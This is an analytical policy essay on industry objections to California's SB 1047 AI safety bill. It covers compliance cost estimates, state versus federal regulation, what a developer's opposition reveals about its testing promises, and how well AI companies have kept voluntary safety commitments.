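The early end of Anthropic's range passed in August 2026, but its estimate depended on progress in the field as well as on the date. Anthropic has since replaced the 2023 version of its policy, and a statute that copied that version would have kept in law a policy the company had outgrown. It is therefore still plausible that writing particular tests into a statute would be premature.

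The broader claim that it is too early to require safety plans at all was already weak in 2024, and it is harder to defend now that California requires them. In 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. The state can investigate whether the company did what it said in writing it would do, even while researchers disagree about which tests are best.

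## The objections about cost and about state regulation

A developer could find SB 1047's wording clear enough and still object that the bill would cost too much or that California was the wrong government to pass it. Investors and trade groups raised the cost objection mostly on behalf of startups. OpenAI put the objection to state regulation first in its letter and did not mention compliance costs.

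### What the law would add

The "we already do this" argument depends on marginal compliance cost, which is what a developer spends only because of the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, divides compliance costs into administrative costs, such as paperwork, and substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Under SB 1047, a developer that already tested its models would have had mostly administrative costs, while one that had never tested would have had both kinds.

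Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. SB 1047 did not require its yearly audit or signed statement before a release, so neither would have delayed a developer that had already finished its tests. But a developer that had to learn how to test might have released its model two months late. If it expected the model to earn $20 million a month, it would have postponed $40 million of revenue and perhaps lost some of it to a rival.

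### Published estimates

OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave no dollar estimate of the cost of compliance in their letters against SB 1047. The closest estimates are for similar rules elsewhere.

The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for large models, priced the most demanding draft then under negotiation for the European Union's AI Act. It counted only what the draft would add to existing practice. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, which was also SB 1047's threshold, it estimated:

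- 644,000 euros for internal tests, based on five extra staff working for a little over five months
- 410,000 euros for outside evaluators
- 360,000 euros for technical documents and a quality management system

The total is about 1.4 million euros, which The Future Society gave as 0.07 percent of the developer's investment of nearly 2 billion euros. Most of that investment went to chips and other hardware. The percentage would be higher in California's terms, because SB 1047's cost threshold counted only the computing for one model's training. For a $100 million training run, 1.4 million euros (about $1.5 million at the time) is about 1.5 percent.

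Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, reviewed a later stage of the same European effort, the code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that a company already managing major risks responsibly would need at most one more program manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. At the salaries The Future Society used, those three would cost about $900,000 a year.

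Rinehart (2025), an opponent of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, asked several AI language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their answers, reported in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had made a version of the "we already do this" argument, writing that the bill would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. Rinehart thought that legislators tended to play down such costs, but his own estimates amount to the work of only about one employee.

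The last column below compares each estimate with a $100 million training run. For Rinehart's hours it assumes a price of $300 each.

| Estimate by | Rules | Added work or cost | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Draft EU AI Act, 2023 | 1.4 million euros per model | About 1.5 percent |
| Brundage | Second draft of the EU code | Up to three staff | About 0.9 percent for a year |
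| Rinehart | RAISE Act, June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | 0.3 to 0.8 percent |

None of these figures is solid. The Future Society called its own work "back-of-the-envelope", and a language model's guess about hours is weak evidence. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, published by AEI, as Rinehart's article was, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". None of the three estimates includes lawsuits or lost sales. Still, a supporter of strict rules and a critic of them both arrived at small numbers. If SB 1047's audit had added a million dollars to the highest estimate, the total would have been about 2.5 percent of the run's cost.

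Other estimates give much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as 400,000 euros for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. If both figures described the same system, it would have cost about 2.4 million euros to develop. For a $100 million model, 400,000 euros is less than half a percent of the development cost, so we can infer little about frontier developers from the 17 percent figure.

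The low estimates also assume that the developer already does the work. The Future Society's estimate adds five staff to the testing teams that the affected companies already had. A company with no such team might need 20 specialists, who would cost over $9 million a year at the highest salary The Future Society used. That is six times its estimate for a company that already tests.

A single demanding clause can also be a bigger burden than all the paperwork. Brundage found one in the draft code. For the most dangerous models, engineers would have had to spend 75 percent as many hours drawing out a model's abilities for safety tests as on the company's largest other project. He thought a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work to comply. SB 1047 had no such quota.

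The companies' own judgments are consistent with the estimates. Anthropic, which would have had to pay to comply, called the amended bill a feasible burden and expected even the provisions it still disliked to be manageable if the state applied them judiciously. When California passed SB 53, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law that the companies the law covered were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). They still had to work out how to publish their safety policies without giving away trade secrets.

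### Startups and the thresholds

A large developer has a commercial reason to tolerate costs that would hurt its smaller rivals more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of the budget for a smaller model. The Future Society estimates this share at 0.07 percent of investment for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 1.3 percent for one trained with 10^24. Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that large software companies already employ many lawyers, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

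SB 1047 addressed this problem with thresholds. In his July letter, Wiener insisted that startups were not covered, because the duties applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that startups would soon cross the thresholds and that some already had.

The firm's evidence about cost was thin. It wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and pointed out that several of its own companies had raised more than that from investors. But a startup could raise $150 million, train three models for $30 million each and spend the rest on staff without ever training a covered model.

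The firm confused two thresholds in its argument about computing power. It counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. The three models were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold for them was 10^26 operations.

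Andreessen Horowitz also compared the bill to export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than today's phones. The comparison is a good argument against a threshold based only on operations, because the same number of operations gets cheaper every year. The bill's additional $100 million threshold was meant to keep it from covering models as they became cheaper to train. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's later bill, cites an estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A developer could therefore pass the computing threshold and still fall outside the bill. As chips improved, the cost threshold would have exempted more and more models.

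Andreessen Horowitz's objection about modified copies was stronger. The July text set no cost threshold for fine-tuned models, and no threshold of any kind for some other modified copies. The firm read this to mean that the law would apply to anyone who changed a covered model in any way, including startups building on free models. Wiener wrote in his letter that developers had no obligations unless they used "massive amounts of compute" in fine-tuning, but he did not mention the other copies.

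In August the legislature added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so a company that spent less no longer counted as a developer. At mid-2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so the threshold would have exempted few companies until the price of computing fell by about half.

Part of the dispute was about the word "startup". Wiener was right that the bill spared small companies, but a young company with enough money, such as xAI, could have trained a covered model. xAI was founded in 2023 and was worth $18 billion by early 2024.

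The thresholds also could not protect startups from indirect effects. Many small companies build products on models that larger ones release for free. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would discourage small companies from using such models, and a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), warned that the impact would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'". If Meta had stopped releasing its largest models because of SB 1047, a three-person startup would have lost a free model even though the bill imposed no duties on it. Neither letter estimated how likely that was.

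### OpenAI's case for federal regulation

OpenAI argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It said that federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute had the expertise to handle these risks, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. It also wrote that decisions about open and closed models were tied to export controls and investment rules, which the federal government sets. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead over countries like China.

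The argument about expertise is strong when someone has to judge a test result, because whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous may depend on classified information that California does not have. But a state lawyer does not need to know virology to see that a company skipped a test it promised to run. Anthropic suggested that California could make up for its lack of expertise by using the AI Safety Institute's guidance in its own rules.

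OpenAI conceded that someone should regulate frontier models, and it supported the bill's aim of making sure that companies develop and release them safely. It also saw a role for states in dealing with deepfakes and biased hiring software, and in helping to build data centers and power plants.

OpenAI did not call the testing, safety plans, audits or whistleblower protections unreasonable, and it did not complain about liability, vague wording or the thresholds. Wiener was nearly right when he said that the company had not criticized a single provision. OpenAI did object to having the Attorney General and a new state board enforce the bill, but only because they were state authorities. It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation, but did not name a provision that would do so.

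The federal measures that OpenAI supported were not substitutes for SB 1047. It named three bills in Congress:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.
- The CREATE AI Act would widen access to computing and other resources for research.
- The NSF AI Education Act would pay for training the AI workforce.

OpenAI introduced them as part of a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but by its own description, none would have required a developer to test a model, write a safety plan or hold back a dangerous release.

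OpenAI closed by comparing AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said are regulated mainly by the federal government. But states regulate both too. State commissions oversee local telephone service, and California's privacy law applies to companies that do business online.

According to PYMNTS, Wiener agreed "that ideally Congress would handle this", but he pointed out that it had not and doubted that it would. Anthropic started from the same position as OpenAI, telling Newsom that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but like Wiener it feared that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time". The two companies therefore disagreed less about which government should regulate than about whether to wait for Congress and risk having neither a state law nor a federal one.

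### How much a patchwork costs

Fifty different state laws would cost more to follow than one federal law, but how much more depends on how the laws differ. New York's final RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the New York law "another unique state standard". A developer can meet both deadlines with one safety program by filing a report with each state within 72 hours.

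*SB 53 FAQs* similarly argues that the bill would require little more of a company that complied with the laws New York and Michigan were considering, because their requirements were much the same. This argument holds as long as states copy each other. If one state required developers to publish a test procedure and another required them to keep it secret, a developer could not comply with both, however much it spent.

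Complying with similar laws can also be expensive if regulators ask for the same facts in different formats. Brundage noticed this problem in the European code and recommended letting companies submit the public reports they already write, with a supplement for anything missing. States could also allow this.

### The prediction that companies would leave

The warning that AI companies would leave California combined the objections about cost and about state regulation. Encina Advisors, a consulting firm, predicted that uncertainty about liability would cause large parts of the state's AI industry to close or move away, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* added that the state would lose the departing companies' tax revenue. OpenAI expected engineers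 and entrepreneurs to leave, and quoted Representative Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

Fortune reported that Wiener called the claim that AI companies would leave California a "tired argument". In his July letter he had explained that a company could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. He also mocked the idea that the industry would move to rival cities, saying "Miami and Austin are not a thing."

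Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill's text did not say this. The firm was right that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other connection to the state. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders unless the text says otherwise, so the firm concluded that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. New York's lawmakers avoided this problem in the RAISE Act, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as covering companies that "develop, deploy, or operate" frontier models in their state.

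It is less clear whether the gap would have let anyone escape. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening commerce between states, and cited National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), a Supreme Court case that California won. The Court allowed the state to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. A court could similarly have applied SB 1047 to a model trained in Texas and sold to Californians. The firm's argument was stronger for a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it in California, because SB 1047's duties began with training and did not depend on a sale.

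The firm's evidence that companies would leave was mixed. It cited Tesla's move to Texas and a new Apple campus in North Carolina, and said that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs in 2023. It did not show that regulation had caused those losses, and Apple kept its headquarters in California. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. That evidence is stronger, but it suggests that a company might withhold a model from Californians, not that it would leave the state. Withholding a model would mean giving up customers in what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy.

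The cost of compliance alone would hardly have justified a move. Suppose a developer with 500 employees could avoid $1.5 million in compliance costs per model by relocating, at a cost of $50,000 per employee. The move would cost $25 million, enough to pay for compliance on 16 models, and some of its researchers would probably refuse to go. A company would need a stronger reason to leave, such as fear of the uncertain liability that Encina Advisors cited.

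### What each objection predicts

A firm that objects only to the cost of a law should accept a cheaper one. It might ask for fewer audits, a higher threshold or permission to reuse existing reports. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests passing a law now but letting it take effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would reduce the cost of writing reports and running automated tests, but not the cost of a compulsory waiting period or of tests that need human experts.

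An investor worried only about startups should drop its objection once a law clearly exempts them. The coalition that wrote on 23 August did not soften its opposition after the new fine-tuning threshold was introduced, and said the amendments had left most of its core concerns unresolved. But liability was one of those concerns, so its continued opposition does not show that its worry about startups was insincere.

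A firm that objects only to state regulation should support an equivalent federal law, with compulsory tests, published safety plans, outside checks and penalties. It should also oppose both mild and strict state laws, since it considers the states the wrong level of government to regulate AI. During the debate over SB 53, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz warned that state legislation of any sort would overburden AI companies, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That warning is consistent with objecting only to state regulation, but also with wanting no binding rules. A company's response to a bill in Congress that would cancel state laws without replacing them would help show which position it holds, because a company that objected only to state regulation would ask for federal duties in place of the state ones.

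## What a developer's opposition can show

Developers had reasons to oppose SB 1047 that had nothing to do with skipping tests, including liability, vague wording, cost and the role of the states, so a company's opposition cannot prove that its promise to test was empty. It is evidence of that only if companies that would break the promise are more likely to oppose such a bill than companies that would keep it.

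### How much opposition counts

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 100 developers that have all promised to test their models. An observer thinks 70 would keep testing under pressure, for example if a rival were about to overtake them, and the other 30 would stop. Before any bill appears, the observer is therefore 70 percent confident that a given developer would keep testing. Suppose half of the 70 reliable developers oppose the bill, because they fear lawsuits or want a federal law, and 90 percent of the 30 unreliable developers also oppose it.

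- **Opponents:** 35 companies that would keep testing and 27 that would stop. The chance that an opponent would keep testing is 35 in 62, or about 56 percent.
- **Supporters:** 35 companies that would keep testing and 3 that would stop. The chance for a supporter is 35 in 38, or about 92 percent.

So opposition should lower the observer's confidence, but more than half of the developers that oppose the law would still keep their word. Support changes the estimate more, because few unreliable developers support the law.

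The result depends heavily on the share of reliable companies that have good reasons of their own to object. The table shows the result for different values of that share, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of reliable companies that oppose the bill | Confidence in an opponent | Confidence in a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 21 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 56 percent | 92 percent |
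| 80 percent | 67 percent | 82 percent |
| 90 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

Opposition to a bill is strong evidence that a developer is unreliable if the bill is so mild that hardly any reliable company would object, but it is no evidence if the bill is so flawed that reliable companies object as often as the others. Opposition to SB 1047 therefore became stronger evidence in August 2024, when the legislature removed the perjury clause and the penalties for harmless violations, because a reliable company then had fewer reasons to object.

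Nobody knows what share of the developers who opposed the bill did so in good faith, but criticism from people and groups that had made no promise to test suggests that a company could. Representative Lofgren had no testing program to abandon, and she, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face all criticized the bill without rejecting the goal of safe development. Even a sponsor of the bill gave an explanation for the opposition that had nothing to do with testing. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who said that technology firms were not used to being responsible for their products' effects and that "liability is alien to tech".

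In a reply to Meta, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Wiener warned that some in the industry opposed "any and all forms of AI regulation". He meant this as a criticism, but it also makes a company's opposition weaker evidence about its testing, because a company that opposes every bill would have opposed this one whether or not it tested its models.

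The observer's initial confidence also matters. Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it, and Kokotajlo said he had witnessed a breach of its internal safety rules in 2022. If they had begun with 30 percent confidence instead of 70, the same opposition would have reduced it to about 19 percent. They would have ended up far more doubtful than the first observer, but mostly because of what they had seen at the company.

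### The value of being free to stop

A voluntary commitment leaves a company free to drop the practice, and a company that intends to test may still value that freedom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 20 percent chance that a rival will release a similar model while the developer is still testing its own. If that happened, finishing the tests would cost the developer $500 million in lost business. If it would cut the tests short in that case, the freedom to do so is worth 20 percent of $500 million, or $100 million.

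That is about 40 times the highest estimate of what a law like SB 1047 would add to the cost of a $100 million model. The company can therefore truthfully say that the tests are affordable and that it plans to run them, and still oppose a law that requires them. The "we already do this" argument has a gap here because it compares the law with what a company does now and leaves out what the company might want to do later.

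The freedom to cut tests short is worth less to a company that cares about the consequences. If the developer counted the added danger of releasing a half-tested model as a $200 million loss, it would gain only $300 million by cutting the tests short, and the freedom would be worth $60 million. The freedom is worth nothing to a company that would finish the tests whatever its rivals did.

SB 1047 would have removed only part of this freedom. A company facing a $500 million loss might have risked a first fine, which would have been at most $10 million for a model at the bill's cost threshold. Court orders and the prospect of tort suits after a disaster would probably have deterred the company more than the fine.

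### Conditional promises and false ones

If a company opposes a law because it wants to stay free to skip testing when testing would put it too far behind, its promise to test is conditional. That is different from a false promise, which the company never meant to keep.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 unreliable companies in the first example made conditional promises and 10 made false ones, and that 90 percent of each group oppose the bill. The 62 opponents would then be 35 companies that would keep testing, 18 that made conditional promises and 9 that made false ones. Opposition raises the chance that a company's promise is conditional from 20 percent to 29 percent, and the chance that it is false from 10 percent to about 15 percent. Someone who accuses an opponent of lying would need much better evidence than its opposition to the bill.

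A conditional promise can still mislead people if the company does not state the condition. If a company had privately added "unless a rival does it first" to its Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, it would have given the public a false impression, even if it meant to keep the rest. OpenAI later put such a condition in writing. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

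A conditional promise protects the public least when protection matters most, because companies are most tempted to skip tests when competition is fierce, and competition may be fiercest when models are improving fastest. Kokotajlo told the news outlet CalMatters, in an article The Markup carried, that he did not trust OpenAI to follow its own procedures "when push comes to shove". Wiener raised the same worry without accusing anyone when he argued that promises may shift under new leaders and competitive pressure.

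### Why a sincere company might want a law

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that others believe its maker will keep. A sincere developer has trouble making one, because an insincere developer can publish the same words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Managers who intend to put safety first may later face shareholders who want them to cut corners.

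A law can make the promise more credible by penalizing a developer that breaks it. A developer could benefit from being bound in this way, because its customers and employees would have more reason to trust it, and a rival that believed it would finish its tests would have less reason to rush. A company that opposes such a law turns down these benefits, so its opposition is some evidence that it wants to be able to break the promise, even when its stated objections are reasonable.

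The American chemical industry shows what can happen when no outsider enforces companies' promises. After the deadly accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and a long fall in public trust, the industry's main trade association started a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The program did not require outside checks, and in the program's first decade the association expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements.

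In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some statistical tests suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox noted that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

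King and Lenox describe how such a program can act as a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell good performers from bad ones once all have signed the same code. If AI commitments work the same way, an observer should not be 70 percent confident in a developer just because it has signed one. A developer that does the tests also has a reason to welcome outside checks, because without them outsiders find it harder to distinguish it from one that doesn't. Opposition to audits is therefore more suspicious than opposition to liability, which a careful company has good reason to fear.

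A careful company has another reason to want its rivals checked. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A disaster at one AI company could similarly damage public trust in all of them.

The comparison with chemicals may be too pessimistic, because frontier developers are few and closely watched. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's program, which also covered few companies and had a better record. But a federal regulator backed that program and could inspect plants and order them to shut down.

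### When fear of rivals leads to support

Fear of falling behind rivals can make a company oppose a legal requirement, but it can also make the company support one that binds its rivals too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage against firms that prioritize speed.

In the earlier example, the developer saw a 20 percent chance that a rival would release first and make testing expensive. If a law made most rivals finish their tests too, that chance might fall to 4 percent. The freedom to stop testing would then be worth only $20 million, and the company might give it up in return for more careful competitors. If the company mainly feared a foreign developer that American law could not reach, the chance would stay near 20 percent. So of two equally sincere companies, one could support the law while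 the other opposed it, because they disagreed about which rival was most dangerous.

Companies can also support rules for selfish reasons. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to AI and argues that large technology companies have strong incentives to describe problems in ways that favor the rules they can most easily meet. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that AI developers may lobby for safety standards that keep newcomers out, and notes that the heads of Google and OpenAI both called for more regulation in 2023.

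Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed the renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its biggest competitors far more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter one. Its early opposition was not evidence that it couldn't comply, and it could have backed the stricter standard for competitive advantage without any concern for the climate.

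Strategic support makes both support and opposition weaker evidence of a company's reliability. Suppose 30 percent of the unreliable companies in the first example, rather than 10 percent, support the bill to burden their rivals. Confidence that a supporter is reliable then falls from 92 percent to about 80 percent, while confidence that an opponent is reliable rises from 56 to 62.5 percent. SB 1047 gave companies little opportunity to use this tactic because its $100 million threshold exempted most small companies. It would have put the heaviest new burden on rich developers that did little testing.

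### Five developers in 2024

Of the five, OpenAI's conduct gives the most support to the former employees' suspicion, but it is still ambiguous. OpenAI could have opposed the bill because it sincerely believed in federal regulation, or because it wanted no binding rules and expected Congress to do nothing, in which case asking for a federal law carried little risk. The omissions in its letter are more revealing. The letter thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions but proposed no changes to the bill, and none of the federal bills it named would have required testing. Saunders and Kokotajlo also noted in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that the company had warned it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act and had then stayed. This is a reason to discount OpenAI's similar prediction about California, but it is little evidence of whether the company would keep testing.

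Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence for judging its opposition. In July it listed the changes it wanted and wrote that it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made". It also told the legislature that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which was an unusual statement from a private company. When the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic moved toward support, as a company with real objections to the text would do.

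Anthropic deserves limited credit because the changes weakened the state's powers and the final bill resembled the company's own policy, so it would have had less to add than some rivals. Its promise also had limits, since in 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development, partly because of competition, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can therefore support a law while making only a conditional promise. If it knows it may not keep that promise when its rivals aren't bound by it, it has a good reason to want a law.

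The evidence about Google is thin. The Markup quotes its warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, while the Reuters report in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. Neither warning mentions testing. Google could also have been sincere about its framework and still had reason to fear a legal duty, because the framework was not due to be fully in effect until early 2025. A developer with a finished program would not have had that reason.

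Meta had the clearest independent reason to object, because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. People had downloaded them more than 300 million times by August 2024. A company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so a legal duty to prevent misuse would have worried even a very careful developer of open models. In its June letter, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. The complaint about open source makes Meta's opposition weak evidence of bad faith, but the complaint about benchmarks is harder to reconcile with its promise at Seoul a month earlier to set its own risk thresholds.

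xAI is a warning against reading too much into support. Elon Musk called his endorsement "a tough call" and cited more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. But Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, also noted that he had sued OpenAI twice and had just opened a large new computing cluster for xAI. A wish to burden OpenAI is possible, though the bill would probably have required more new work from xAI, which had not yet published a safety framework. A post on social media also committed the company to nothing. If observers had relied on positions alone, they would have trusted xAI to test its models more than OpenAI, which had a published framework and had reported its tests.

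### Observations that would separate the explanations

A company's stated position is consistent with too many motives to show why the company holds it, but its other conduct can help. Each observation in the table would favor one explanation over others.

| What a company does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It names changes that would win its support, gets them and then supports the bill | Its objections to the text were real |
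| It gets the changes and finds new objections | The first objections were not its main reason |
| It fights audits and honesty rules that carry no penalty for honest mistakes | It does not want outsiders to know how well it tests |
| It hires independent auditors while opposing the bill | It objects to the law, not to scrutiny |
| It rejects a state law but backs an equally strict federal one | It objects to state regulation |
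| It accepts a law once its main rivals are also subject to it | Its promise depended on what rivals did |
| It supports only rules that cost its rivals more than itself | It wants a competitive advantage |
| It finishes its tests after a rival has released first | Its promise holds under pressure |
| It cuts the tests short and says so | Its promise was conditional |
| It cuts the tests short and hides it | Its assurances about testing are not trustworthy |

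Some of this evidence was visible in 2024, such as Anthropic's response to the amendments and OpenAI's failure to propose any. The most useful evidence would be how a company tests when a rival is ahead, but outsiders could rarely see that. An auditor with access to the test records could compare the tests a company planned with those it ran before a rushed release.

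## How well voluntary commitments have been kept

A company's record of keeping its promises is better evidence of its reliability than its position on a bill. By December 2026 the White House commitments were more than three years old and the Seoul commitments more than two. The leading developers had done much of what they promised on testing and publication, but some safety reports came late or not at all, and outsiders could confirm almost nothing about security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each loosened promises that could have delayed them while a rival went ahead.

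### Four tests of a binding promise

"Voluntary" describes how a company takes on a commitment, not how hard the commitment is to escape. A loan contract is voluntary too, but a court will enforce it. Four questions help to measure how binding a promise is:

- Can the company change the promise on its own?
- Can outsiders check whether the company has kept it?
- Does anything happen to the company if it breaks the promise?
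- Is the wording precise enough for anyone to say that the company has broken it?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems smarter than people. The promise was precise, but only OpenAI could measure how much the research team received. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this triggered no accountability mechanism.

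Other promises are worded too loosely to break. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three companies' safety frameworks on outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company that never invited an outside tester could argue that it had kept such a promise.

| Commitment | Can the company change it alone? | Can outsiders check it? | What follows from a breach? | Is it precise? |
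|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Not the text, but it can stop complying | Mostly not | Criticism | Seldom |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 | No | Yes | Criticism | Yes |
| Seoul promise to hold back a model above the company's risk threshold | Yes, by moving the threshold | Seldom | Criticism | Only if the threshold is |
| A company's own safety framework | Yes | In part | Criticism and, since 2026, possible fines in California | It varies |

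Rost rated six ways of governing AI, or systems like it, on six requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments failed four of them, including accountability, which required that outsiders can see what a company does, that the company has to justify itself to someone, and that someone can penalize it. Rost rated American regulation of medical devices that use AI "strong" on accountability. The ratings are one person's judgment, and Rost describes self-reporting as the only check on developers, which leaves out the outside reviews of 2026.

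### What deception law adds

A company that makes a voluntary promise still has to tell the truth about it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. California and other states have similar laws, which their attorneys general can enforce.

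The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The company paid no fine but accepted an order not to mislead users about privacy again. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC could apply the same law to a promise about AI safety, but much would depend on the wording. If a developer announces that biologists tested its new model before release, and they did not, that is a false statement about a past event, and the company's records could prove it. If the developer says it will test every future model, then tests the next two and skips the third, the promise was deceptive only if the developer never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after changing its mind. A developer that openly announces a weaker policy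 has a good defense, because customers can read the new version. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have probably never heard of its developer's tests for biological weapons.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares, even privately, may not mislead buyers about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. But courts tend to excuse vague or hopeful statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's published ethics code. The court read the code as aspirational, not as a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. Courts might treat a safety framework full of phrases such as "as appropriate" the same way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed in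 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The company's legal exposure has probably grown since then, because many more investors may now rely on what it says about safety.

Regulators have used both laws against smaller companies over their claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The same year, two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. None of these cases involved a frontier developer or catastrophic risk. The FTC also began investigating OpenAI in 2023, but asked mainly about data security and false statements about people. These laws deter companies from lying about past tests much more effectively than from abandoning future ones.

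### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the public records of the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

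The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), which each scored at least 60 percent. The companies most likely to train a model covered by SB 1047 therefore had better public records than the rest.

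The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about half of the points available to them, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

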